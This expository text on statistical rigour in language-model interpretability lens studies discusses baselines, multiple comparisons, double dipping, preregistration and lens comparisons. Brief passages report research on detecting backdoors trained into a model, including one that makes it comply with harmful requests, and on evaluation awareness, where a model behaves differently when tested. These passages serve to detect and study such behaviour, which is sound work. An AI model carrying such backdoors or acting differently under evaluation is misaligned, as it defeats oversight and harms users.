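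A summary over several datasets can hide a failure on one of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an attempt to predict, from J-lens readouts just before the reply, whether a specially trained model would write a certain marker. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The best readout score had a median AUC of 0.717 over four benchmarks, but the individual AUCs were 0.821, 0.777, 0.657 and 0.516, the last of which is close to chance.

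### Baselines

An aggregate means little without a baseline, and each kind of baseline tests a different rival explanation. Suppose a model labels product reviews as positive or negative, and a researcher suspects that it detects the sarcasm in some of them before choosing a label. The target prompts are sarcastic reviews such as "Wonderful, it broke on the first day."

A matched control prompt would be "Terrible, it broke on the first day," which makes the same complaint and has the same correct label. "Wonderful, it arrived on the first day" would be a poorer control because it changes the label as well as the sarcasm. A word like "disappointed" could then separate the two sets even if it had nothing to do with sarcasm.

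The researcher can also keep the text and change the instruction, for example by asking the model to count the words in the review. If "irony" appears just as often, the model probably detects sarcasm whenever the text contains it, and the readout isn't specific to labelling.

Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself shows whether later training introduced the concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a model trained to act as an assistant with its base model, which had only learned to predict text. After assistant training, words of empathy and concern about safety appeared in the readouts while the model was still reading the user's message.

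A more drastic baseline is the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used this baseline to test probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. The probes were trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using activations from BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. Much of the information about sentiment and parts of speech is already in the input tokens, and it survives a pass through random layers.

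To get a baseline for a word, the researcher applies the lens to ordinary text and records how often each token reaches the top ten. "Irony" should reach the top ten more often on the target prompts than on ordinary text. For interventions, the simplest baseline is an edit of the same size along a random direction.

The last comparison is with simpler methods. On the Minerva-7B prompts, the logit lens missed only four of the 25, so most of the detections didn't depend on the newer lens. A text-only method can be harder to beat. In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a reader describes using the J-lens to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, against 0.690 for TF-IDF, which weights the words in a text by how distinctive they are. That lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so they consider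 it unproven that the lens adds anything to reading the transcript.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call for fair comparisons of this sort on real tasks that aren't cherry-picked. They report that such evaluations are still uncommon and that interpretability tools haven't been consistently useful in them.

### Choosing between two words

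In the invented study, the researcher has 40 sarcastic reviews and 40 matched controls. They compare 200 tokens by counting the prompts in which each token reaches the top ten at least once. Two of the tokens give these results:

| Token | Sarcastic reviews | Controls | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "review" | 30 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 0.31 |
| B: "irony" | 14 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0.0007 |

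"Irony" appears in the readouts for about a third of the sarcastic reviews, seven times as often as for the controls. "Review" appears for more than twice as many of the sarcastic reviews, but almost as often for the controls, so it probably reflects the kind of text the model is reading. "Irony" is therefore the better candidate to test.

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if sarcasm makes no difference. "Irony" appears in 16 of the 80 prompts. If those 16 were a random draw, the probability that at least 14 of them were sarcastic would be

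[C(40,14)·C(40,2) + C(40,15)·C(40,1) + C(40,16)] / C(80,16) ≈ 0.0007

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

A p-value of 0.0007 for "irony" would be strong evidence if the researcher had considered no other token. With 200 tokens, we would expect up to ten to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the p-value for "irony" is above that. A p-value this low could turn up by chance in as many as 15% of such searches. The dead salmon appeared to show brain activity because the analysis omitted a correction for multiple comparisons.

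Even dividing by 200 is too lenient if the researcher scanned the whole vocabulary and kept the 200 most promising tokens. The researcher has then made 100,000 comparisons, so the threshold is 0.0000005.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than choosing candidates requires. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the selected tokens. "Irony" would pass under this procedure if two other tokens had smaller p-values, because the threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 3 × 0.00025 = 0.00075. But if those two tokens were "ironic" and "sarcasm", the three would hardly count as separate discoveries.

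A permutation test takes such overlaps into account. The researcher randomly exchanges the labels "sarcastic" and "control" within each matched pair and records the largest gap among all 200 tokens. After repeating this B times, they calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of shuffles whose largest gap is at least as big as the observed one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same formula for comparisons with random networks. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, because 1/21 is 0.048.

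On this evidence, "irony" is worth testing causally, but it isn't yet a finding. If it is a false lead, the researcher will have run one failed experiment.

### Double dipping

Before running that check, the researcher might look for the layers and positions where "irony" best separates the two sets of reviews, then report how well it separates them there. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). It means using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it, when the selection itself makes the hoped-for result more likely. The analysis is circular to the extent that its assumptions determine its results.

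Their main example uses brain scans of people judging pictures of objects. In one task people decided whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that responded differently to any two conditions. They split the scans into a training half and a test half only after this selection. They could apparently decode both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy.

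The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, because double dipping had created that finding. Double dipping had also exaggerated the accuracy for the kind of object, which fell to about 75% but remained significant.

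Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. They don't conclude that the main claims of all 57 are wrong, because some distortions may be small or irrelevant to those claims.

The same error can occur in lens studies. Suppose each of the 200 tokens appears in 20% of both sarcastic and non-sarcastic reviews. With 40 reviews of each kind, the largest of the 200 gaps would typically be about ten reviews, for example 13 against 3. A researcher who picked that token and reported its gap on the same reviews would have an impressive result, but the expected gap on new reviews is zero.

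Correcting for multiple comparisons during selection doesn't prevent bias in a later test on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D. They located it by comparing A with D, using a proper correction, then compared A with B inside the region they had found. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 runs, when only about five would be expected by chance. Voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their activity under A, and the same noise made A look more active than B.

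The remedy is to split the data into two sets before selecting anything. A researcher can explore the first set freely, then use the second for the test. For brain scans, Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest putting odd-numbered runs in one set and even-numbered runs in the other, so that dependence between neighbouring measurements doesn't carry over between sets. The equivalent for prompts is to split by template or source. Two reviews that differ only in the product name are nearly the same observation, so one can't serve as a held-out test of the other.

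### Testing the chosen word

This remedy is fairly easy to apply with language models, because a researcher can write more prompts. In the invented study, the researcher writes 40 new sarcastic reviews and 40 new controls, keeps the layers and positions fixed, and checks only "irony". It appears in 11 of the sarcastic reviews and 3 of the controls. The gap has shrunk, as one would expect after choosing one of the largest of 200 gaps. But the researcher made only one comparison this time, so the p-value of 0.018 is low enough to support the claim that the lens shows "irony" more often when a review of this kind is sarcastic.

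To test whether the model uses "irony" when it labels reviews, researchers swap it for "sincere". If it does, the model should then label some sarcastic reviews as positive. A random vector is a weak control because, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, it may lie mostly in directions that later layers ignore. For a stronger control, they ran a model on chat text and took the difference between its activations at two random token positions. Because the model produced both activations, their difference probably lies in directions that it uses.

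The researcher tries both controls and measures task accuracy on the 40 sarcastic reviews and on 60 sincere ones. The invented results are as follows:

| Edit | Sarcastic reviews labelled correctly | Sincere reviews labelled correctly | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 of 40 | 57 of 60 | 93% |
| "Irony" swapped for "sincere" | 26 of 40 | 56 of 60 | 82% |
| Random direction | 35 of 40 | 57 of 60 | 92% |
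| Difference between two activations | 34 of 40 | 57 of 60 | 91% |

The swap changed the model's label from negative to positive on ten sarcastic reviews, while one control edit changed one label and the other changed two. Accuracy on the sincere reviews barely moved, so the swap didn't simply break the model. Eight of the ten changes were on reviews where the readout had shown "irony", which is consistent with the edit working through that component.

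A general push towards "positive" could still explain the result if the sincere complaints were too clear-cut for a small push to change their labels. The researcher therefore also compares the scores behind the labels. Suppose the swap raises the score of "positive" relative to "negative" by 3 on the sarcastic reviews but only 0.2 on the sincere complaints. The push is then specific to sarcasm, and the researcher can claim that exchanging these components changes how the model labels some short sarcastic reviews. The model still labelled 26 of the sarcastic reviews correctly after the swap, so either it has other ways of handling sarcasm or the edit left some of the concept in place.

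### Preregistration and exploration

The statistical test was one of many choices the researcher made. Fisher's test ignores that each sarcastic review has its own control. A paired test counts only the pairs in which "irony" appears for one review and not the other. For the original counts of 14 and 2, its p-value could be from 0.0002 to 0.002, depending on which reviews the appearances came from. The lowest of these values is below the Bonferroni threshold, but the p-value from Fisher's test was not. Someone who tries both tests and reports only the lower p-value has made another selection from the same data.

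Preregistration prevents this by having researchers record the hypothesis and the analysis before they see the results. Psychologists adopted it after many well-known findings in their field failed to replicate. For a lens study, researchers would specify the word, the layers and positions, the aggregate, the control prompts, the statistical test, the strength of the edit, and which result would count against the hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends preregistration for the field, along with open sharing of recorded activations.

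The main objection to strict rules is that they stifle exploration. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens could show a protein's biological function when the model had read only its raw sequence. People often find such things by browsing readouts, without a list of expected words. If researchers could report only what they had planned to look for, many useful hypotheses would never reach anyone who could test them.

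This is a good argument against preregistering exploration, but not against preregistering the test that follows. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow unlimited exploration of the first dataset, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. A researcher who explores freely, labels the result as exploratory and then preregisters a test on new prompts loses very little.

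A lens experiment may take only minutes, so someone could run it before registering the plan. Having another person write the held-out prompts after registration would help. Registering a plan also doesn't improve a poor control prompt.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues limited the researcher's freedom in a different way. They built the baseline into the measurement and had an AI agent interpret the results. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Both versions read the same text, and the researchers subtract one activation from the other:

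δ_(ℓ,j) = h^ft_(ℓ,j) − h^base_(ℓ,j)

Here h^ft and h^base are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models at layer ℓ and position j. The researchers used the middle layer and averaged the difference between the two activations at each of the first five positions over 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Subtracting removes the original model's activations on the same text, and averaging removes most of what is peculiar to any one sample, which leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning added.

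They decoded this shift with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records the words the model then predicts. They also used the shift to steer the model. One model had come to prefer cats after training only on number sequences. Applying Patchscope to this model's shift on unrelated text gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models built on seven original models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had trained on harmful advice, six had trained on a game in which they hide a word, and one was the cat model. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. These figures use the best of the five positions, which inflates them, although the researchers also used the best position for their baselines.

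An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. It received the decoded words and examples of steered text, and it could send a few prompts to both versions of the model. Competing agents had no access to activations, but they could send more prompts and also received ordinary responses to the 20 prompts used for steering. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 required roughly the right topic and a 4 required specific details.

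| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The comparison is convincing because the prompting-only agent had ten times as many prompts and still did much worse. Minder and colleagues also describe their agent as over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but the baseline succeeded only 1% of the time, so one or two extra successes would change that ratio a lot. Prompting alone worked very well on the word-hiding models, which openly reveal the game they were trained on.

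The researchers also tested whether the shift affects the output. On three models, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the shift with the original model's component. This hurt all three models' predictions of the fine-tuning data much more than the control edits did. On ordinary text, the edit improved two models, which suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting. It made the third, Gemma 3 1B, slightly worse, but so did the control edits. Without those controls, the researchers might have concluded that Gemma relied on this particular direction for ordinary text.

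These success rates apply to narrow fine-tuning, in which all the examples share a theme. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no readable trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the false-fact training data, none of the agents averaged above grade 2. The method will therefore probably reveal much less about an ordinary chat model.

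## Comparing three lenses: how the measure of success decides the winner

Minder and colleagues decoded their activation differences with the logit lens. Another lens would have ranked the words differently, and no lens is best at everything. On tests its inventors designed, the J-lens is best at showing intermediate concepts. The tuned lens is best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens is often worst at that. Part of the dispute over whether the J-lens works comes from people measuring different things.

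### Recovering a known concept

The Anthropic team that introduced the J-lens assembled six sets of prompts: multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, poetry, and typos. Each prompt requires the model to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The team fixed that concept, always a single token, and the token position in advance.

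Their measure is pass@k, the share of concepts that appear among the top k tokens at any layer. To get one number per lens, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If a concept's best rank over all layers is r, and K is the largest k on the plot, the concept contributes approximately

1 − ln r / ln K

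to the average, or nothing if r exceeds K. With K = 1,000, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, a rank of 10 contributes 0.67 and a rank of 100 contributes 0.33. Falling from first to tenth costs as much as falling from tenth to hundredth, which suits researchers who read only the top of each list.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens trailed both and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, because it mostly predicts the next token, which in those two sets is a full stop or a line break.

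The test suits the J-lens partly because it leaves out concepts without a single-token name, which the J-lens can't show. The J-lens may also favour certain kinds of concept. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Ostrow and colleagues, who found that the J-lens preferentially picks up directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across contexts. A concept that the model uses in only one kind of context would be harder to find.

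### Taking the best layer

If a hit at any layer counts as success, a lens can score well with a single good layer, however poor the rest are. Suppose three lenses each give 25 lists for a prompt, one per layer, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and K is 1,000. Lens A ranks the concept first in one layer and far from the top in the others. Lens B ranks it third in 20 layers. Lens C returns random lists.

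| Lens | Score using the best layer | Score averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| A: first in one layer | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| B: third in 20 layers | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Random lists | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Lens A scores higher than lens B on the best layer but much lower on average. Both scores are valid. An intermediate concept may exist for only a few layers, and averaging would lower a lens's score for showing this accurately. But someone who doesn't know the concept in advance doesn't know which of the 25 lists to believe, and would probably find lens B more useful.

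The best-layer score can also hide an advantage of the J-lens. On a multi-hop question whose answer is "red" because the planet is Mars, the J-lens showed words for colour, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 (on the team's scale of 0 to 100) it returned fragments such as "vah". The score credits both lenses for "Mars", no matter how early they found it. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda similarly notes that a version of the J-lens that considers only the current position beats the logit lens only mildly on these tests, although the Anthropic team found it noticeably better in earlier layers. The concepts are probably still present in later layers, where the logit lens can read them too.

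### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The Anthropic team also measured how closely each lens's probabilities matched the model's own next-token probabilities. The tuned lens matched best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens matched worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

On the Mars question, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared in only some of its lists, ranked lower. A tuned lens can show the answer before the model has worked it out, because early activations already indicate what kind of word comes next, and the learned map can produce the most likely word of that kind.

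In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens scored better than the logit lens because its constant term favours the same words on every prompt. The matrix it learned there is close to the identity, so the constant is almost the only difference between the two lenses. When the researchers removed it, the two lenses' readouts became almost the same.

The team calls the J-lens's poor prediction a feature rather than a defect. That is reasonable for a tool meant to show intermediate concepts, since the best possible predictor would show only the output. But poor prediction isn't evidence of a good readout, because a lens that returned random words would also predict poorly.

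### Causal measures

The researchers also compared how much the lenses' vectors affect the output. They ablated each lens's vector for the intermediate concept and calculated the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after, p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all tokens y, and the result is zero if the ablation changes nothing. On multi-hop questions, ablating J-lens vectors produced roughly twice as much divergence as ablating the other lenses' vectors. The paper's text describes an edit at the readout position, but the results caption describes one at all positions, which would be much larger.

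A larger divergence doesn't mean that the output changed in the predicted way. A J-lens vector is also, by construction, the average direction in which an activation affects a word's score, so removing it should have a sizeable effect. Swaps are a stricter test because a swap succeeds only if the model's top answer becomes the one the new concept implies. In models of three sizes, swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors.

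An older benchmark shows how much the results depend on the measure of success. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split an activation into many features for people to label afterwards. They tried to make four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3 8B, mention ten topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, while completing open-ended prompts. For the lenses, they set the topic word's score to a multiple of the highest score in the readout, then used a pseudoinverse to convert the edited scores back into an activation.

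The logit lens and tuned lens generally succeeded most often for an edit of a given size. The probes classified their data with 100% accuracy but steered less well, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations in that data. A supervised dictionary of features did better than the lenses on Gemma 2 2B, the only model it was available for. When the text had to stay about as coherent as normal, the logit lens succeeded roughly 50% of the time and the tuned lens 60%. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any edit.

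The benchmark counts a success when the word appears in the output. This favours the lenses, because the logit lens's vectors are the directions that the unembedding uses to raise a word's score. Making a word appear is also a different task from changing an intermediate concept and letting the model work out a new answer, which is where the J-lens did better. Barez and colleagues still overstate the case when they call interventional utility "largely absent" from the logit lens and the tuned lens. Both were among the best methods tested in 2024 for making a model say a word.

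### How many prompts, and how to average them

The number of prompts used to build a J-lens can also affect a comparison. The Anthropic team varied it from 1 to 1,000 and found that 10 were enough to beat the other two lenses, with modest gains after that. Nanda reports that a lens built from four prompts seemed to do reasonably well on a model with 397 billion parameters.

Early layers need more prompts than later ones to reach the same precision. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis on the forum LessWrong, measured the sampling error on GPT-2 medium and found that it shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. The error at layer 4 was about four times as large as at layer 20, so matching layer 20's precision would take about 16 times as many prompts. More prompts don't remove the error from approximating the later layers with a single matrix.

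Researchers also have to choose which positions to include. Leaving out the first few tokens of each prompt made no meaningful difference on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it mattered a lot on GPT-2 in the failed replication described below. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference code skips the first 16 positions because they act as attention sinks, which attract attention whatever they contain. The code also sums over later positions, whereas the published formula averages over them. If the formula gives every pair of positions equal weight, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the final rescaling removes. If it averages separately for each source position, the sum gives more weight to early source positions because more text follows them.

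Even among versions of the J-lens, the best choice depends on the measure. The Anthropic team also tried holding the attention pattern fixed, so that the derivative leaves out how a nudge would change attention in later layers. This can increase the causal effect of the vectors, but the standard recipe with a simple mean was slightly better at showing intermediate concepts.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

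The best-known negative result comes from a self-described beginner who compared the J-lens with the logit lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The beginner wrote the code with help from AI and checked it in two sensible ways. The J-lens gave exactly the logit lens's output when J_ℓ was set to the identity, and the derivatives matched the effects of small changes made directly to the network to within about one part in a million.

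On 60 held-out prompts, the author recorded how highly each lens ranked the token the model predicted next. The J-lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, whereas the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On the medium model, the author counts 22 losses in 23 layers and one win by a single rank. But the ranks given for that win, 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, would make it a loss too.

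Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but it still lost everywhere.

This experiment measures next-token prediction, on which the Anthropic team had already reported that the J-lens does worse than the logit lens. The author presents it as a direct test of the claim that the J-lens corrects for changes in coordinates between layers, but none of the 60 prompts had a known intermediate concept to look for. As the author acknowledges, the logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less for a correction to improve.

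On GPT-2 small, at layer 9, the J-lens trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats in predicting later tokens, at every distance up to five positions ahead. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 8 means that the J-lens gave the correct token about 1/3,000 of the probability that the logit lens did. This result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens averages effects on present and later outputs, and Nanda attributes most of its lead over the logit lens to the later ones, so it might be expected to do well on this test.

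This counts against the simple version of the rationale, that the lens predicts what the model will write. It counts less against the version the Anthropic team needs, that a nudge along a concept's vector makes the word more likely on average across many contexts. Log-probability also heavily penalizes a lens for confident errors. The gap was smaller on the medium model than on the small one at every distance, so two models of this size don't show that the problem gets worse with scale. The author thought it did because the medium model's gap grew with distance, from 5.0 to 7.3 nats.

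### Common tokens and outlier dimensions

The same experiments show how a lens can score well without reading any information from the model's activations. GPT-2's final step adds a constant to each token's score, and these constants tend to be higher for common tokens. Both lenses include them. If the rest of the score carries little information, the constants put common tokens such as commas at the top. The model's next token is often a common one, so the lens often ranks it highly.

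Subtracting the constants changed the logit lens's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so most of its apparent success there came from frequency. The J-lens's rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992 in a vocabulary of 50,257, which is worse than a random ordering would typically give. The logit lens still did better at all 11 layers, so although frequency inflated both lenses' scores, it doesn't explain why the J-lens did worse.

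The J-lens's only apparent success came when the author kept just the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ and set the rest to zero. The edited lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but it was returning much the same list regardless of the prompt. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries traced back to two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the residual stream whose values are far larger than the others.

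*Anthropic's J-Lens* also found that the J-lens scored below the logit lens on next-token agreement in GPT-2 medium. It attributes this to a few directions in the average Jacobian that have about ten times the gain of the path that carries the residual stream straight through, and that give too much weight to grammar and punctuation. The proposed fix replaces J_ℓ with J_ℓ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number to choose. Agreement rose steadily with λ, as expected, because a large enough λ turns the J-lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian may contribute something useful. Some of these tests used only 32 samples, and a lead this small could be noise.

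Outlier dimensions can mislead on larger models too, because large values in the residual stream don't necessarily have large effects on the output. *An exploration of the J-lens*, which its author calls about 30% finished, compared how Gemma 4 31B's layers affect its output. The model's final normalisation shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others. When the author measured effects before this step, a handful of directions seemed to account for nearly all of a layer's influence. They mattered little once the calculation included the shrinking, and steering along them barely changed the text. Removing just the top eight coordinates gave almost the same result as including the shrinking.

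### Other open models

If the J-lens failed on GPT-2 because the models are small, it should also struggle on other small models. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial with a live demonstration, ran the Anthropic team's six prompt sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million parameters. Its lens came from 100 Wikipedia passages and took 11 hours to fit on a laptop. The scores are areas under the pass@k curve, using the best of 23 layers:

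| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multi-hop questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets, although both did poorly on the last two. The tutorial also counted how often the J-lens ranked a concept higher than the logit lens did at the same layer. It did so for 16% of the concepts in early layers and 60% at the most favourable layer, where the logit lens did at least as well on the other 40%.

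So the J-lens can win on intermediate concepts even in a small model. This doesn't settle what went wrong on GPT-2, because the model family changed along with the measure. Running the six sets on GPT-2 would help, but only with questions that GPT-2 can answer, which is why Nanda recommends matching the difficulty to the model.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, used the next-token measure on larger models, counting how often each lens's top word matched the model's own. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens tied with the J-lens or beat it in the middle layers. On the 7B version, the J-lens led, matching 10.7% of the time at layer 19 against 2.7% for the logit lens. On Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens led in layers 19 to 26 (11–14% against 6–8%), but the logit lens overtook it near the output.

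These results suggest that the J-lens improves with model size even on this measure, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit the trend well, since the J-lens was again the worst predictor there by KL divergence. The two measures can disagree because one depends only on the top word and the other on all the probabilities. A lens may get the top word right more often and still give most other words the wrong probability.

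The result on a single prompt can also differ from the average. *JLence* asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On the 1.5B model, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 2nd and 4th by layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens never ranked it above 173rd in the middle of the network. "Paris" is the model's next token, so the J-lens was far better at predicting the next token on this prompt, even though it had no average lead at this on ordinary text in the same model.

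### Name the measure and read the tokens

Anyone who claims that one lens beats another should name the measure, the rule for combining layers, and the model. They should also read the tokens the winning lens returned, because a summary score won't show if they were all commas, for example.

Experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues show why both steps matter. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They then subtracted the original model's weights from the backdoored model's, extracted the main directions of change at each layer, and decoded these directions into words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good readout would have "whale" near the top.

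The J-lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It seldom helped when the researchers combined all the layers into one ranking, because it had raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers and these accumulated in the combined list. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent readouts. It improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings.

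They also tried both newer lenses on the kind of activation differences that Minder and colleagues had read with the logit lens. The word's rank improved for backdoors that produced a fixed reply or introduced a topic, but not for one that made the model comply with harmful requests.

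## Swapping unspoken concepts: two-hop questions and country facts

Much of the best evidence that a model uses the words in a J-lens readout comes from two-hop questions, which it can answer only by working out something the question doesn't state. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to the spider, then from the spider to 8. If "spider" in the readout represents the result of the first step, swapping it for an animal with a different number of legs should change the answer.

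### From eight legs to six

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

This swap replaced an intermediate step, unlike the swap of "big" for "long" on the Chinese prompt, which replaced the answer itself. Neither vector corresponds to a number, so later layers seem to have computed the number of legs from whichever animal was represented.

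A single example could still mislead, because six is a common answer to questions about legs, and an edit that merely erased "spider" might produce it by default. The systematic test used 50 two-hop prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the researchers chose each replacement at random from the same category as the original. This makes the default explanation much less likely, since a default answer would fit a random replacement only occasionally. They counted a success when the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer, which happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

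With 50 trials, the 95% confidence intervals are about 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the other two, so the test doesn't establish that larger models respond better. It also doesn't explain the failures. The model may have a second route to the answer on those prompts, or the J-lens vector may capture too little of the concept.

Some concepts have no J-lens vector because their names take several tokens. One prompt refers to Tchaikovsky only as the composer of the ballets *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and the model correctly gives his nationality as "Russian". A swap along the template lens's vectors for the full names, Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, changes the answer to "German", but swaps along the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" don't. Across 112 swaps, 59 of them between multi-token names, the J-lens did much worse on the longer names, whereas the template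 lens did about equally well at every length. So a swap may fail because the lens has no vector for the concept, even if the model uses that concept.

### Does "spider" already contain the answer?

A swap could also succeed without the model looking up the new answer. Spiders and the number eight appear together in text, so the vector for "spider" may overlap with the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". The swap would then insert some of the new answer directly.

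Even a slight overlap could be enough. The swap adds (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s) to the activation, where c_s and c_t are the amounts of the source and target it contains. To a first approximation, the score of any word y therefore changes by

(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)·v_y

Suppose all the vectors have length 1, each animal's vector has an inner product of 0.15 with its own number of legs and 0.05 with the other number, and c_s − c_t is 10. The score of "6" then rises by 10 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 1, and the score of "8" falls by 1. If the score of "8" was originally higher by less than 2, the answer would change to "6" without the model using any fact about ants.

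In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes a related possibility, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might derive a general Frenchness from "champagne" and a direction for capital cities from the question, then add the two to get Paris, without ever identifying France as a step. Swapping France for China would then replace Frenchness with Chineseness, and the sum would become Beijing.

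Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the intermediate vector works only because it contains some of the answer. They swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the "ant" vector worked only because it contained some "6", swapping it would act as a weak answer swap and start to take effect at the same depth. In the trials on Sonnet 4.5 where swaps succeeded, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

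One would expect this result if the model works in two steps. Writing "6" into an early layer does little because later layers still compute 8 from "spider", while writing "ant" there works because the lookup hasn't happened yet. Nanda accepts the result as evidence against both the overlap and the Frenchness explanations, since under either one the two swaps should be about equally effective in the middle layers. Using only successful trials probably makes the intermediate swap look stronger than it is, but there is no obvious reason it would make the swap look earlier. The overlap explanation could still be correct for some prompts, since a median doesn't show individual results.

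Another experiment avoids the problem because the link between concept and answer exists only in the prompt. The model sees a series of choices between A and B that ends in A, reads that the last outcome made it happy or sad, and must decide whether to repeat that choice or switch. At the final full stop, the J-lens shows "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. When the researchers swapped the two plans, the model answered B to the happy prompt and A to the sad one. A built-in overlap between the vector for "switch" and B can't explain this, because "switch" would mean A if the series had ended in B. Nanda says he has basically no good alternative explanation for the result, but the experiment used only one pair of prompts.

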